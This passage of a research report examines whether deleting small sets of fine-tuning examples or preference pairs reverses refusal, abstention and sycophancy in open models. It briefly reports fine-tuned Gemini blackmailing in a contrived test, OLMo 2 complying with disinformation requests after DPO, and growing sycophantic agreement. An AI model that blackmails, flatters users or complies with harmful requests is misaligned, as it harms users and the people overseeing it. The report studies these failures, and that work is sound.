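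Smaller studies have found similar variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two models on two ordinary instruction datasets with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of several training recipes for Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of needless refusals on XSTest differed by as much as 8 points.

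### How many runs are enough

A standard deviation of 3 points across seeds is a reasonable starting assumption for the refusal rate. The highest and lowest of three runs would then differ by about 5 points on average, close to the median gap that Cao and colleagues found. The assumption also fits *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026), which reports standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.3 points over five seeds in the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on math problems.

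If a developer trains n models with the targeted deletion and n with random deletions, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/n). The table shows what this means at the usual 5% significance level.

| Runs in each group | Standard error | Smallest significant difference | True shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
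| 12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The smallest observed difference that is significant is about 4 points with 4 runs in each group and about 2.5 points with 12. But an audit would miss a true shift of either size about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To be detected 80% of the time, a shift has to be about 6 points with 4 runs in each group, or 3.5 with 12.

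These figures also assume that the developer already knows the standard deviation. If the developer must estimate it from the eight runs alone, the smallest significant difference rises from 4.2 to 5.2 points, and the shift needed for 80% detection rises from 5.9 to about 7.

The number of runs grows with the square of the noise. To detect a true shift of δ points 80% of the time, each group needs roughly

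n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. A 10-point fall takes 2 runs per group if σ is 3. For Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca, the three seeds had a standard deviation of about 14, which would require 31 runs per group. An estimate from three runs is very rough, but this is a reason to measure the noise before planning the rest of the audit.

Showing that a deletion had an effect is also easier than showing that it reversed the claim. Suppose the refusal rate averages 89.6% after random deletions and 78% after the targeted one, with 4 runs of each. The 11.6-point difference is far larger than chance would explain. However, the 78% average has a standard error of 1.5 points, so its 95% confidence interval goes up to 80.9%, and the claim that the rate is at least 80% might still hold. With 12 runs and the same average, the interval would end at 79.7%, which would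 confirm the reversal.

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. Heimann and Jacob trained on the same examples with two ways of weighting the tokens in the loss, using the same five seeds for both. The new weighting kept the refusal rate higher with every seed, by 4.8 points on average. Their t-statistic implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the runs had been independent, the standard deviations for the two weightings would imply about 4.6 points. Pairing may help less in a removal audit, because deleting examples changes the batches even when the seed stays the same.

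The two most relevant removal studies differ a lot in how they treat this noise. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition by combining 4 initializations with 3 data orders. These runs are not fully independent, and if initialization caused most of the variation, they would provide little more information than 4 independent runs. Luo and colleagues used several random sets as controls but did not report repeating their targeted deletions with different seeds. They followed each model's behavior throughout training, which averages out some fluctuation between checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run share a seed and so can't replace separate runs.

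### Other sources of error

**Scoring and testing on the same prompts.** A selector that scores examples with the test prompts may find examples that matter for those prompts and few others. This is a fair way to look for the worst case if the claim concerns only a benchmark score. To claim that the model refuses harmful requests in general, the developer needs to test the deletion on new prompts. Luo and colleagues kept the 300 prompts they used for scoring separate from both the training data and the tests. Paulo and colleagues scored examples with the same 44 questions they used to measure misalignment, then checked that scores from only 22 of them gave similar results on all 44, including the 22 used for scoring. Their better evidence is that scores based on one category of questions, such as medical and physical dangers, also predicted behavior on the other categories.

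**Picking the best of many candidate sets.** Suppose a developer tests ten sets that have no real effect, with one run each and a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest apparent drop will average about 4.6 points. Searching over set sizes creates the same problem, since the smallest set that crosses the threshold may have done so by luck. Doing new runs for the chosen set corrects for the luck in both cases. Paulo and colleagues instead trained separate models on each tenth of their ranking, so their conclusion about the scores didn't depend on one favorable cutoff. Luo and colleagues compared whole training trajectories, which guards against picking a favorable checkpoint.

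With a batch size of 16, removing 20% of the 5,900 examples in one of Paulo and colleagues' datasets shortens training from 369 steps to 295, so the model might change less simply because it trained less. Random deletions of the same size control for this. Paulo and colleagues also repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of steps, which made almost no difference. Luo and colleagues kept training at one pass through the data, so their targeted and random deletions each removed about 12 of 500 steps. That reduction probably matters little, because in the runs where Cao and colleagues saw refusal weaken, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 20 points halfway through training and 22 by the end.

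Luo and colleagues kept one data order throughout, while Paulo and colleagues averaged over three. A fixed order removes one source of noise, but the result may be specific to that order. Even with a fixed order, deleting an example changes the later batches, because every example after it moves forward. A developer could avoid this by leaving the examples in place and setting their loss to zero. This would keep the number of steps the same and make pairing by seed more useful.

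**Judge error.** Suppose a judge recognizes 95% of refusals and mislabels 5% of other answers as refusals. A true fall of 10 points in the refusal rate will look like a fall of 9. This kind of error only makes an effect look smaller, but errors that differ between the two groups can create an effect that isn't there. Cao and colleagues had two judges label every answer. The judges agreed on whether the answer complied 98.7% of the time for models trained with adapters, but only 93.3% for fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent. For one of those models, one judge put harmful compliance at 80% and the other at 73%. If deleting examples makes a model's answers less fluent, a single judge could report a change in refusal that another judge would not. Paulo and colleagues compared their judge's scores with those of a second model and found a correlation of about 0.9. Luo and colleagues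 relied on one judge for each benchmark.

A model that picks its words at random can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Fraser and colleagues found noticeable variation across five runs of the same test on an unchanged model, and fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Many of these errors cancel out when the results are combined into a rate across prompts. On a test of 300 prompts, they would add about 1.6 percentage points of noise if they were independent and equally likely in either direction. The paper recommends taking at least ten samples per prompt or always choosing the most probable next token, which gave the most stable behavior.

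### What an audit can establish

If the average refusal rate falls below 80% in new runs without the chosen examples, but stays near 90% when random examples are removed instead, the behavior is fragile under that training recipe. This conclusion is statistical, unlike a reversal in a regression, because the average comes from a limited number of runs. It also may not hold for another model.

If the rate stays above 80%, the audit shows only that this search found no set that reverses the claim. The developer may also have run too few seeds to detect a fall. A useful report of a negative result would give the selectors, set sizes, number of runs and smallest shift that the audit could reliably have detected. Other researchers could then test a specific claim, such as "No set of up to 100 examples from three selectors lowered refusal by more than 4 points."

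As of December 2026, no published audit appears to report a perturbation-inducing proportion for refusal, sycophancy or honesty in a fine-tuned language model, although such a figure could exist under another name. Luo and colleagues studied abstention and refusal with random controls and three set sizes, but they set no threshold for reversal. Paulo and colleagues used a closer method, with repeated runs and a wide range of removal fractions, but they also set no threshold, and they measured broad misalignment after training on bad advice. A reader could choose a misalignment rate and look in their results for the smallest removal that reached it, but choosing the rate after seeing the results would lose the protection that step 1 provides.

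## Refusal and abstention after deleting supervised examples

In 2026, two groups deleted supervised fine-tuning examples that they expected to matter for a behavior, retrained, and compared the result with random deletion. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of the data and found no reliable effect on abstention or refusal. Rosser and Lee deleted 10% and then 25%. This had no more effect than random deletion on most of the seven behaviors they tested, but refusal fell.

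### Abstention in four models

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues reported experiments on four open base models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B). They trained each on the same 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public mixture of instruction data, and used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their predicted effect on abstention. They took 1,600 "supporting" examples from the top of the ranking, where extra weight was predicted to raise abstention, and 1,600 "opposing" examples from the bottom, where it was predicted to lower abstention.

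In one supporting example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because she is fictional. In one opposing example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant gives a vague comparison anyway.

If the scores are right, deleting the supporting examples should lower abstention and deleting the opposing ones should raise it. Doubling an example's weight should have the opposite effect to deleting it. Luo and colleagues retrained every model under each of these changes and tested ten checkpoints on 1,800 prompts from AbstentionBench, with another language model as the judge. Their main measure was abstention recall on questions whose answers nobody knows.

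These predictions did not hold reliably. The effects were inconsistent across models and checkpoints, and deleting supporting examples sometimes increased abstention. Trying other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

These results don't show that abstention is robust, because the selector couldn't predict the direction of the effect and so probably missed the most damaging 2.5% of the data. The examples identified as important also varied between models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their supporting examples and 49.5% of their opposing ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But 12.5% to 15.2% of Gemma3-4B's opposing examples were supporting examples for one of the other models, so the same conversation can be predicted to have opposite effects in different models.

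Rewriting had much clearer effects. The table shows abstention recall when Luo and colleagues kept the 1,600 prompts and replaced their answers with abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Supporting examples rewritten | Opposing examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
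| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Abstentions on random prompts raised recall by at most 5.5 percentage points, while abstentions on the selected prompts raised it by 7 to 21. EK-FAC therefore found prompts whose answers affect recall, even though deleting those prompts had little effect. In OLMo2-1B, it also did better than eight other ways of choosing examples to rewrite, including gradient size and training loss. The ranking from OLMo2-1B usually worked on the other three models too, so a developer might not need to compute scores on a large model.

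The gain came with lower precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate), which fell from 77% to 68% in OLMo2-7B after the opposing examples were rewritten. General ability declined little. OLMo2-1B's score on grade-school math fell by about two points, but it fell by as much when randomly chosen examples were rewritten instead.

Abstention is the only part of honesty that either study tested by deletion, and the evidence on it is narrow. The models abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable questions even before deletion, so the behavior was already rather weak. Rewriting also helped mainly on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds that Luo and colleagues used for scoring. Results on questions that depend on opinion or leave out necessary information changed much less. An audit of "honesty" would therefore need a separate target, and probably a separate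 candidate set, for each kind of question. It would also need a separate test for lying.

### Refusal in OLMo2-7B

Luo and colleagues then repeated the procedure for refusal, using 300 harmful prompts to score the examples. The table shows the deletion results for OLMo2-7B on five sets of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer.

| Benchmark | Full data | Supporting deleted | Opposing deleted | Random deleted |
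|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (harmful) | 0.792 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Do Anything Now | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.677 | 0.643 |
| TrustLLM jailbreaks | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.728 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| HarmBench | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Average | 0.805 | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.772 |

On the first benchmark, deleting either end of the ranking gave exactly the same score. On average, deleting the supporting examples lowered the score by 1.3 points. Deleting the opposing examples lowered it by 0.7 points, when it should have raised it. Random deletion lowered it by 3.3 points and gave the lowest score on all five benchmarks, although a worst-case search should find deletions that lower the score more than random ones do.

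Most of these differences are probably noise, since a random deletion leaves nearly all the refusal examples in place. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-13B on math problems, harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points, depending on the seed. They started from a finished chat model, so the noise here may be smaller, but a difference of one or two points between single runs is still very weak evidence of a real effect.

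Two features of the experiment could also have hidden a real effect. Luo and colleagues measured refusal early in training, while the safety score was still rising, so the table doesn't show what a fully trained model would do. Also, one of the target responses that defined refusal for EK-FAC declined a harmful request by citing a lack of data rather than safety, so the ranking may have mixed refusal with abstention.

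Rewriting examples again changed the behavior much more than deleting them. Replacing the supporting examples' answers with refusals raised the average from 0.805 to 0.849, while doing the same to random examples gave 0.797. Rewriting answers to weaken refusal had a far larger effect, lowering the average to between 0.46 and 0.55. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.55, so most of the drop came from training on the new answers and little from losing particular old ones.

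It is less clear whether the stronger refusal made the model worse at handling harmless requests. The XSTest score halved, as described earlier, which means many more needless refusals, but the score on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak rose from 0.644 to 0.764. Luo and colleagues define every score so that higher is better, so the two results conflict.

### Seven behaviors in a reduced OLMo 3

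In experiments published in July 2026, Rosser and Lee made much larger deletions. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on 100 billion tokens rich in math, code, instructions and worked reasoning. To save compute, they trained a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the OLMo team's supervised fine-tuning data.

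They chose seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

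For each behavior, a language model scored the answers to 100 questions against a rubric. Rosser and Lee then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, with a probe, with a method based on how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations, and with a language model that read every example.

For most behaviors, no selector did better than random deletion. The clearest case is telling users that their feelings are valid. About 0.2% of the training examples (50) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". A deletion of 2,500 examples is large enough to include all 50, yet the model validated feelings as often afterward as before.

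The selectors may still have missed some of the 50. Rosser and Lee told the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference and hedging, although its rubric gave the highest score to explicit validation. A more direct test would have been to use a keyword search and delete every example that contains the word "feeling". That would remove roughly 300 examples, only 1.2% of the data, and make it clear exactly what had been removed.

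Deleting the examples that the probe chose for ethical frameworks sharply reduced that behavior, but the training run had failed. The retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on the other six behaviors, and it had barely learned to act as an assistant. Without those six measurements, the deleted examples would have looked influential.

For the both-sides behavior, Rosser and Lee also deleted progressively more examples, using the judge's ranking. The behavior declined just as fast as it did when they deleted examples at random.

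They also tried rewriting the training data to remove the bold markers, but the share of the model's answers that used bold did not fall. This is their most surprising result and one of the least settled. A quick informal replication found that removing bold from the right part of the data did help. The replication also found bold in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, perhaps because the questions differed.

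### Refusal as the exception

When Rosser and Lee removed the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest, refusal fell more than when they removed examples at random.

They checked this by training the adapter on only one part of the data. When trained only on coding problems, or only on science and reasoning problems, the model still gave liberal answers and presented both sides. Formatting and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. This removes far more than 25% of the data, so it is a harder test for the behaviors that survived. If coding problems alone produce both-sides answers, then training on conversations about ethics or politics is not necessary for them.

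Next they added back the 25% of examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal. Refusal returned, to a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10%, so those examples, together with coding problems, are enough to produce refusal. But 25% of the full dataset is 6,250 examples, and a random set of that size would also include some refusals. Adding back such a set would show how much the ranking contributed.

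Two further tests suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to refuse. Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which tends to put it into the role of an assistant. This closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model for some behaviors, but it did not increase refusal. They also cut off a fine-tuned model's answers just before a behavior appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It produced most of the behaviors on its own, except refusal and validation of feelings.

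Validation of feelings seems to have come from the fine-tuning data, as refusal did, but deleting the supervised examples didn't remove it. Rosser and Lee's main hypothesis, that fine-tuning draws out many behaviors the model already had, doesn't account for this behavior. A later section discusses this hypothesis.

### Whether the selectors worked

The selectors may have failed to beat random deletion because they were bad. To check, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which they knew the cause of a behavior, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They then tested each selector by using it to choose half of the dataset to delete.

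| Selector | Bad advice among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here. The misalignment disappeared even though the judge left 163 pieces of bad advice in the data. EK-FAC did little better than random deletion. Their rates differ by 1.8 points, which is about one standard error with 800 answers per rate, even before allowing for differences between seeds. EK-FAC deleted more bad advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment.

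The control shows that not all the selectors were broken, but it is much easier than the real task because the bad advice made up half of the data and came from a single source. A judge that can pick out risky financial advice may still fail to find the few hundred examples that cause a conversational habit, especially if those examples don't show the habit.

Rosser and Lee report that only 49% of their reduced model's responses scored above zero on a test of whether they were usable answers from an assistant, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Models that scored lower on the behaviors often scored lower on this test too, so some of the apparent loss of a behavior may just be a loss of coherence.

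The researchers also worried that mid-training had already taught the behaviors, since its data included Tülu 3. They repeated two of the deletion experiments starting from the model before mid-training. This model needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Deletion worked somewhat better there, particularly for validation of feelings at 10%, but they still considered the effect surprisingly small for such a rare phrase.

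### A related result on Gemini

No full independent replication of either study appears to have been published as of December 2026. The closest work is Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a June 2026 post about different behaviors in a different model. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's supervised data, with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

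A small group of prompts mattered for each trait. The 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date mattered for the doubts about the year, and the 540 where an answer involved roleplay mattered for blackmail. Using OLMo's original answers on those prompts removed the trait, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. This matches what Luo and colleagues found for abstention, but in a stronger model and with examples that people chose by guessing what might matter rather than by using influence scores.

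### Why the two studies disagree about refusal

Luo and colleagues found that targeted deletions lowered refusal less than random deletions did, while Rosser and Lee found that they lowered it more. Their experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | OLMo2-7B | Reduced OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 1,600 of 64,000 (2.5%) | 2,500 or 6,250 of 25,000 (10% or 25%) |
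| Selectors | EK-FAC | EK-FAC, activation shift, probe, judge |
| Starting point | Base model | Mid-trained model |
| Training | No adapter listed | Rank-64 adapter |
| Measured | Early in training | After training |
| Test | Benchmarks of harmful requests | 100 questions scored by rubric |

The fraction deleted is the most likely explanation. In Google DeepMind's sample of 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, either OLMo's original answer or Gemini's was a refusal for 210 prompts. At that rate, Rosser and Lee's 25,000 examples would contain at most about 525 refusals, so deleting 2,500 examples could remove all of them.

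Luo and colleagues' deletion may have left many refusals in place, because Tülu 3 includes whole datasets of safety examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training data and were often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two filters that each removed 20% of Tülu 3, a much larger share than Luo and colleagues deleted, and both left more than half of its two main safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The filters targeted data that degrades safety, so they are only a rough guide to what a search for refusals would remove.

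If this explanation is right, the fragility of refusal in the reduced OLMo 3 is unsurprising, since a model that sees no refusals in fine-tuning doesn't learn to refuse. It would be more worrying if deleting 50 of the 525 had the same effect, but neither study tested this. Rosser and Lee did not report a deletion as small as 2.5% for refusal, and Luo and colleagues varied the deletion size only for abstention.

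The choice of selector is another possible explanation. Rosser and Lee got their best results on refusal with the probe and the judge, and EK-FAC was the weakest selector in their control experiment. Luo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with other selectors only for rewriting, so it is unknown whether removing 1,600 examples chosen by a judge would have lowered refusal in OLMo2-7B.

Differences between the starting models explain the disagreement less well. OLMo 3 had already seen Tülu 3 in mid-training, which should have made its refusals harder to remove, but they were easier to remove. The training setup could matter more. An adapter trained briefly on 25,000 examples may learn refusal only weakly and lose it easily, while a measurement taken early in training may miss an effect that develops later. The tests also measure different things. A model that keeps refusing but stops redirecting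 the user could lose points on Rosser and Lee's rubric without becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. None of these explanations has been tested, nor has the possibility that chance produced part of the disagreement.

A modest experiment on a single model could separate the two leading explanations. It would delete 2.5% and 10% of the data, choosing examples with EK-FAC, with a judge, and at random, and compare the results with a model trained on everything. With four seeds for each condition, this would take 28 training runs. If EK-FAC and the judge both failed at 2.5% and succeeded at 10%, the cause would be the size of the deletion. If the judge succeeded at 2.5% where EK-FAC failed, the cause would be the selector, and refusal would depend on a smaller part of the data than either study has shown.

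## Harmful compliance and sycophancy learned from preference data

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning and can undo part of what the model learned from the supervised examples. If a preference pair contains a refusal and an answer that complies with a harmful request, and the compliant answer is mislabeled as the better one, training on that pair pushes the model away from refusing. Omitting a refusal from the supervised data only leaves the model without that example.

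The DPO loss determines how strongly each preference pair affects training. Let m be the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the label a probability of P = 1/(1 + e^−m), and the loss is −ln P. The slope of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − P), so each pair pushes m up with a strength of 1 − P. When DPO starts, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so m is zero and every pair pushes with a strength of 0.5.

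If other pairs have already taught the model to favor refusing a request by a margin of 2, one more pair that prefers the refusal pushes with a strength of only 0.12. A pair with the opposite label pushes with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as hard. Like the upset votes on Chatbot Arena, mislabeled pairs push hardest when the rest of the data contradicts them.

Deleting a mislabeled pair removes its contribution to the gradient, while swapping its labels also adds a contribution in the opposite direction. At the start of training, a swap therefore changes the total gradient twice as much as a deletion. This makes a large effect from swapping labels weaker evidence of fragility than an equally large effect from deletion, as with rewritten answers in supervised data.

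### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a real case of lost refusals in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "no more than 50 words". Adding formatting instructions to other harmful requests had a similar effect, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

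To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri built a probe from 150 generated requests that drew a harmful answer only from the DPO model, and only with the formatting instruction. The probe is the average difference between the activations on the DPO model's answers and those on the supervised model's refusals. They ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected responses pointed in the same direction as the probe. They also ranked the pairs with LESS, the gradient method described earlier, and with a language model that scored how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one.

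They then changed the data, repeated DPO from the same supervised model, and sampled 100 answers to each of 120 harmful requests that real users had written. The table shows how far the rate of harmful answers fell, relative to DPO on the original data.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the probe's top 30,000 pairs (7.9%) | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
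| Delete all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs caused no noticeable loss in math or instruction following, but swapping their labels slightly lowered the math score. Once built, the probe was also cheaper to run than the other selectors. Scoring the full dataset with the probe took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient method and $500 in fees for the judge.

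The smallest deletion is the most direct test of whether a tiny part of the data controls the behavior. At 3,000 pairs, or 0.8% of the dataset, the judge and the gradient method both reduced harmful answers more than the probe did. The probe is therefore the best selector at 8% but not at about 1%, and an audit with a small removal budget should not rely on it alone. The 63% figure also comes from removing eight times as large a share of the data as the 1% in this report's opening example. It shows that a moderate share of the pairs caused much of the harmful compliance, but not that a few hundred pairs would have been enough.

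The 84% figure is even less relevant to small removals, because if all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include a response from at least one of any four. Each ranking method also picked a different four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 requests one at a time instead of with their average. The result is still useful to developers because dropping a source is simpler than scoring every pair.

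Each model answered every test request 100 times, so sampling noise should be small. But repeated answers from the same model don't reflect the variation between training runs, so the difference between 78% and 84% may not be meaningful.

### What the responsible pairs look like

The five pairs that the probe ranked highest have little to do with false claims about competitors. In four of them, the user asks for crude or sexual comedy about real people or fictional characters, and in the other, the user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In all five, the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses. A person searching the data for disinformation would probably have passed over them.

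The five lowest-ranked pairs have the reverse pattern: the preferred response is a refusal. In one of them, the request is for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped the pairs automatically, they also found two clusters of harmful requests, one that rewarded compliance and one that rewarded refusal. The dataset therefore rewarded opposite responses to similar requests. If the model's final behavior depends on the balance between the two kinds of examples, removing pairs of one kind could have a large effect even though many of each remain.

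To produce these labels, several models responded to each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the responses against a rubric. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the rejected one was drawn at random from the rest. A compliant answer can score highest because it follows the instructions better than a refusal does. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study of the preference dataset UltraFeedback, points out that reducing several ratings to a single label forces a choice between helpfulness and safety when they conflict.

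Some of the "mislabeled" pairs may therefore reflect a defensible choice. Many people would want a model to write a mocking poem about a politician, and swapping the labels on a pair that ranks the poem above a refusal would teach the model to decline. Needless refusals did rise slightly after both deletion and swapping.

### Lost refusals in other models

The problem extends beyond OLMo 2. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. Three were trained on Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, and the largest on a preference dataset from Tülu 3. After DPO, all four refused fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, so preference training made them more compliant in general.

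Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict such changes before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features that are easier to interpret, and compared how often groups of these features appeared in preferred and rejected responses. For features common across the dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the model's responses changed after DPO, compared with 58% for features tied to a particular kind of prompt.

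The method also traced the behavior to particular preference pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account by the same team, describes a pair whose prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a drug dealer there. The preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, so it has an interest in these results. However, Ai2 (2026), which made Dolci, also attributes part of the loss of refusals to pairs like this.

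Deleting pairs was not the most effective remedy. Reward shaping, which keeps every pair but changes what the model can gain from it, more consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It replaces the reward r with

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. Deletion can at most remove what a pair taught, but a large enough λ can make the model refuse more often than it did before DPO. Reward shaping therefore says little about how much the behavior depended on the penalized examples.

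For narrower behaviors, even the best intervention often failed. Many prompt clusters contained only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. One cluster consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to remove pairs matching this kind of fan fiction, but DPO still made the model more willing to write it. The supervised data contained a much larger cluster of similar requests, so the model may already have learned the behavior, and other preference pairs may have strengthened it.

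Another cluster rewarded praising users for pseudo-profound questions about physics. The best intervention reduced this praise on average, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Of the four narrow behaviors the interventions were meant to prevent, only inventing links to sensitive resources fell significantly. Finding a small cluster that explicitly rewards a behavior is therefore not enough to show that the behavior depends on that cluster.

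### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

In August 2026, Blank and colleagues reported a case in which they could not find such a cluster. DPO on Dolci raised OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, the share of correct answers it abandoned when a user objected, from 12.5% to 31.6%. The reinforcement learning that followed left the rate at about 33%.

Nearly half of Dolci consists of pairs in which the model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. A similar number of pairs have responses from a pool of 23 models, and GPT-4.1 chose the preferred ones. Blank and colleagues trained on each part separately and tried several variations.

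| Training after the supervised stage | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all of Dolci | 31.6% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Supervised training on the preferred responses | 21.3% |

Reversing the labels doesn't change the text of the data, so the difference between 38.1% and 0.6% must come from which response in each pair the model learns to prefer. Reversal is not a practical remedy because it trains the model to resemble the weaker Qwen model. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 58% with the original labels but 39% with the reversed ones, partly because the model trained on reversed labels often gave no usable answer.

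The pairs contain almost no recognizable sycophancy. Only 4% have more than one turn, and a search of these found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. None of the 11 rewarded giving in to a false objection. According to a language model's labels for every pair, 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's views. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A reader of the whole dataset would reasonably expect it to discourage sycophancy.

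Blank and colleagues explain the result by what distinguishes the two models that wrote the responses. If one model always writes the preferred response and another always writes the rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to a response y. DPO then makes the student more like the first model and less like the second, including in ways that no individual pair displays. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, so the student learned to give in more often.

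Across 15 combinations of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. More capable models are often more sycophantic, so the student might be responding to the gap in capability instead. The OLMo 2 models help separate the two explanations, because the 32B version is less sycophantic than the 7B version. Preferring the 32B model's responses left the student's sycophancy rate at 11.9%, and preferring the 7B model's raised it to 17.9%. The rule isn't exact, however. Qwen3-4B was slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B, but preferring its responses lowered the student's rate to 6.6%.

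If this explanation is right, deleting a small set of pairs should have little effect. Consistent with this, sycophancy barely fell when Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs, or 23% of Dolci, chosen with the same kind of probe that Xiao and Aranguri used. They also scored the Qwen pairs by how much more likely the preferred response became when a model was told to yield to social pressure. Training on the top 25,000 produced no more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000, and deleting the top 25,000 did not reduce it.

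Training on random subsets of the Qwen pairs gave the following rates:

| Number of pairs | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The model trained on 75,000 pairs was about as sycophantic as the one trained on all of Dolci, despite missing more than 70% of the dataset. But those pairs all came from the half of the dataset that induces more sycophancy. Deleting that half and keeping the GPT-judged pairs removed more than half of the increase in sycophancy. Sycophancy is thus robust to deleting pairs within a source but much less robust to deleting the source, and a developer might learn more from a record of which models wrote the responses than from the responses themselves.

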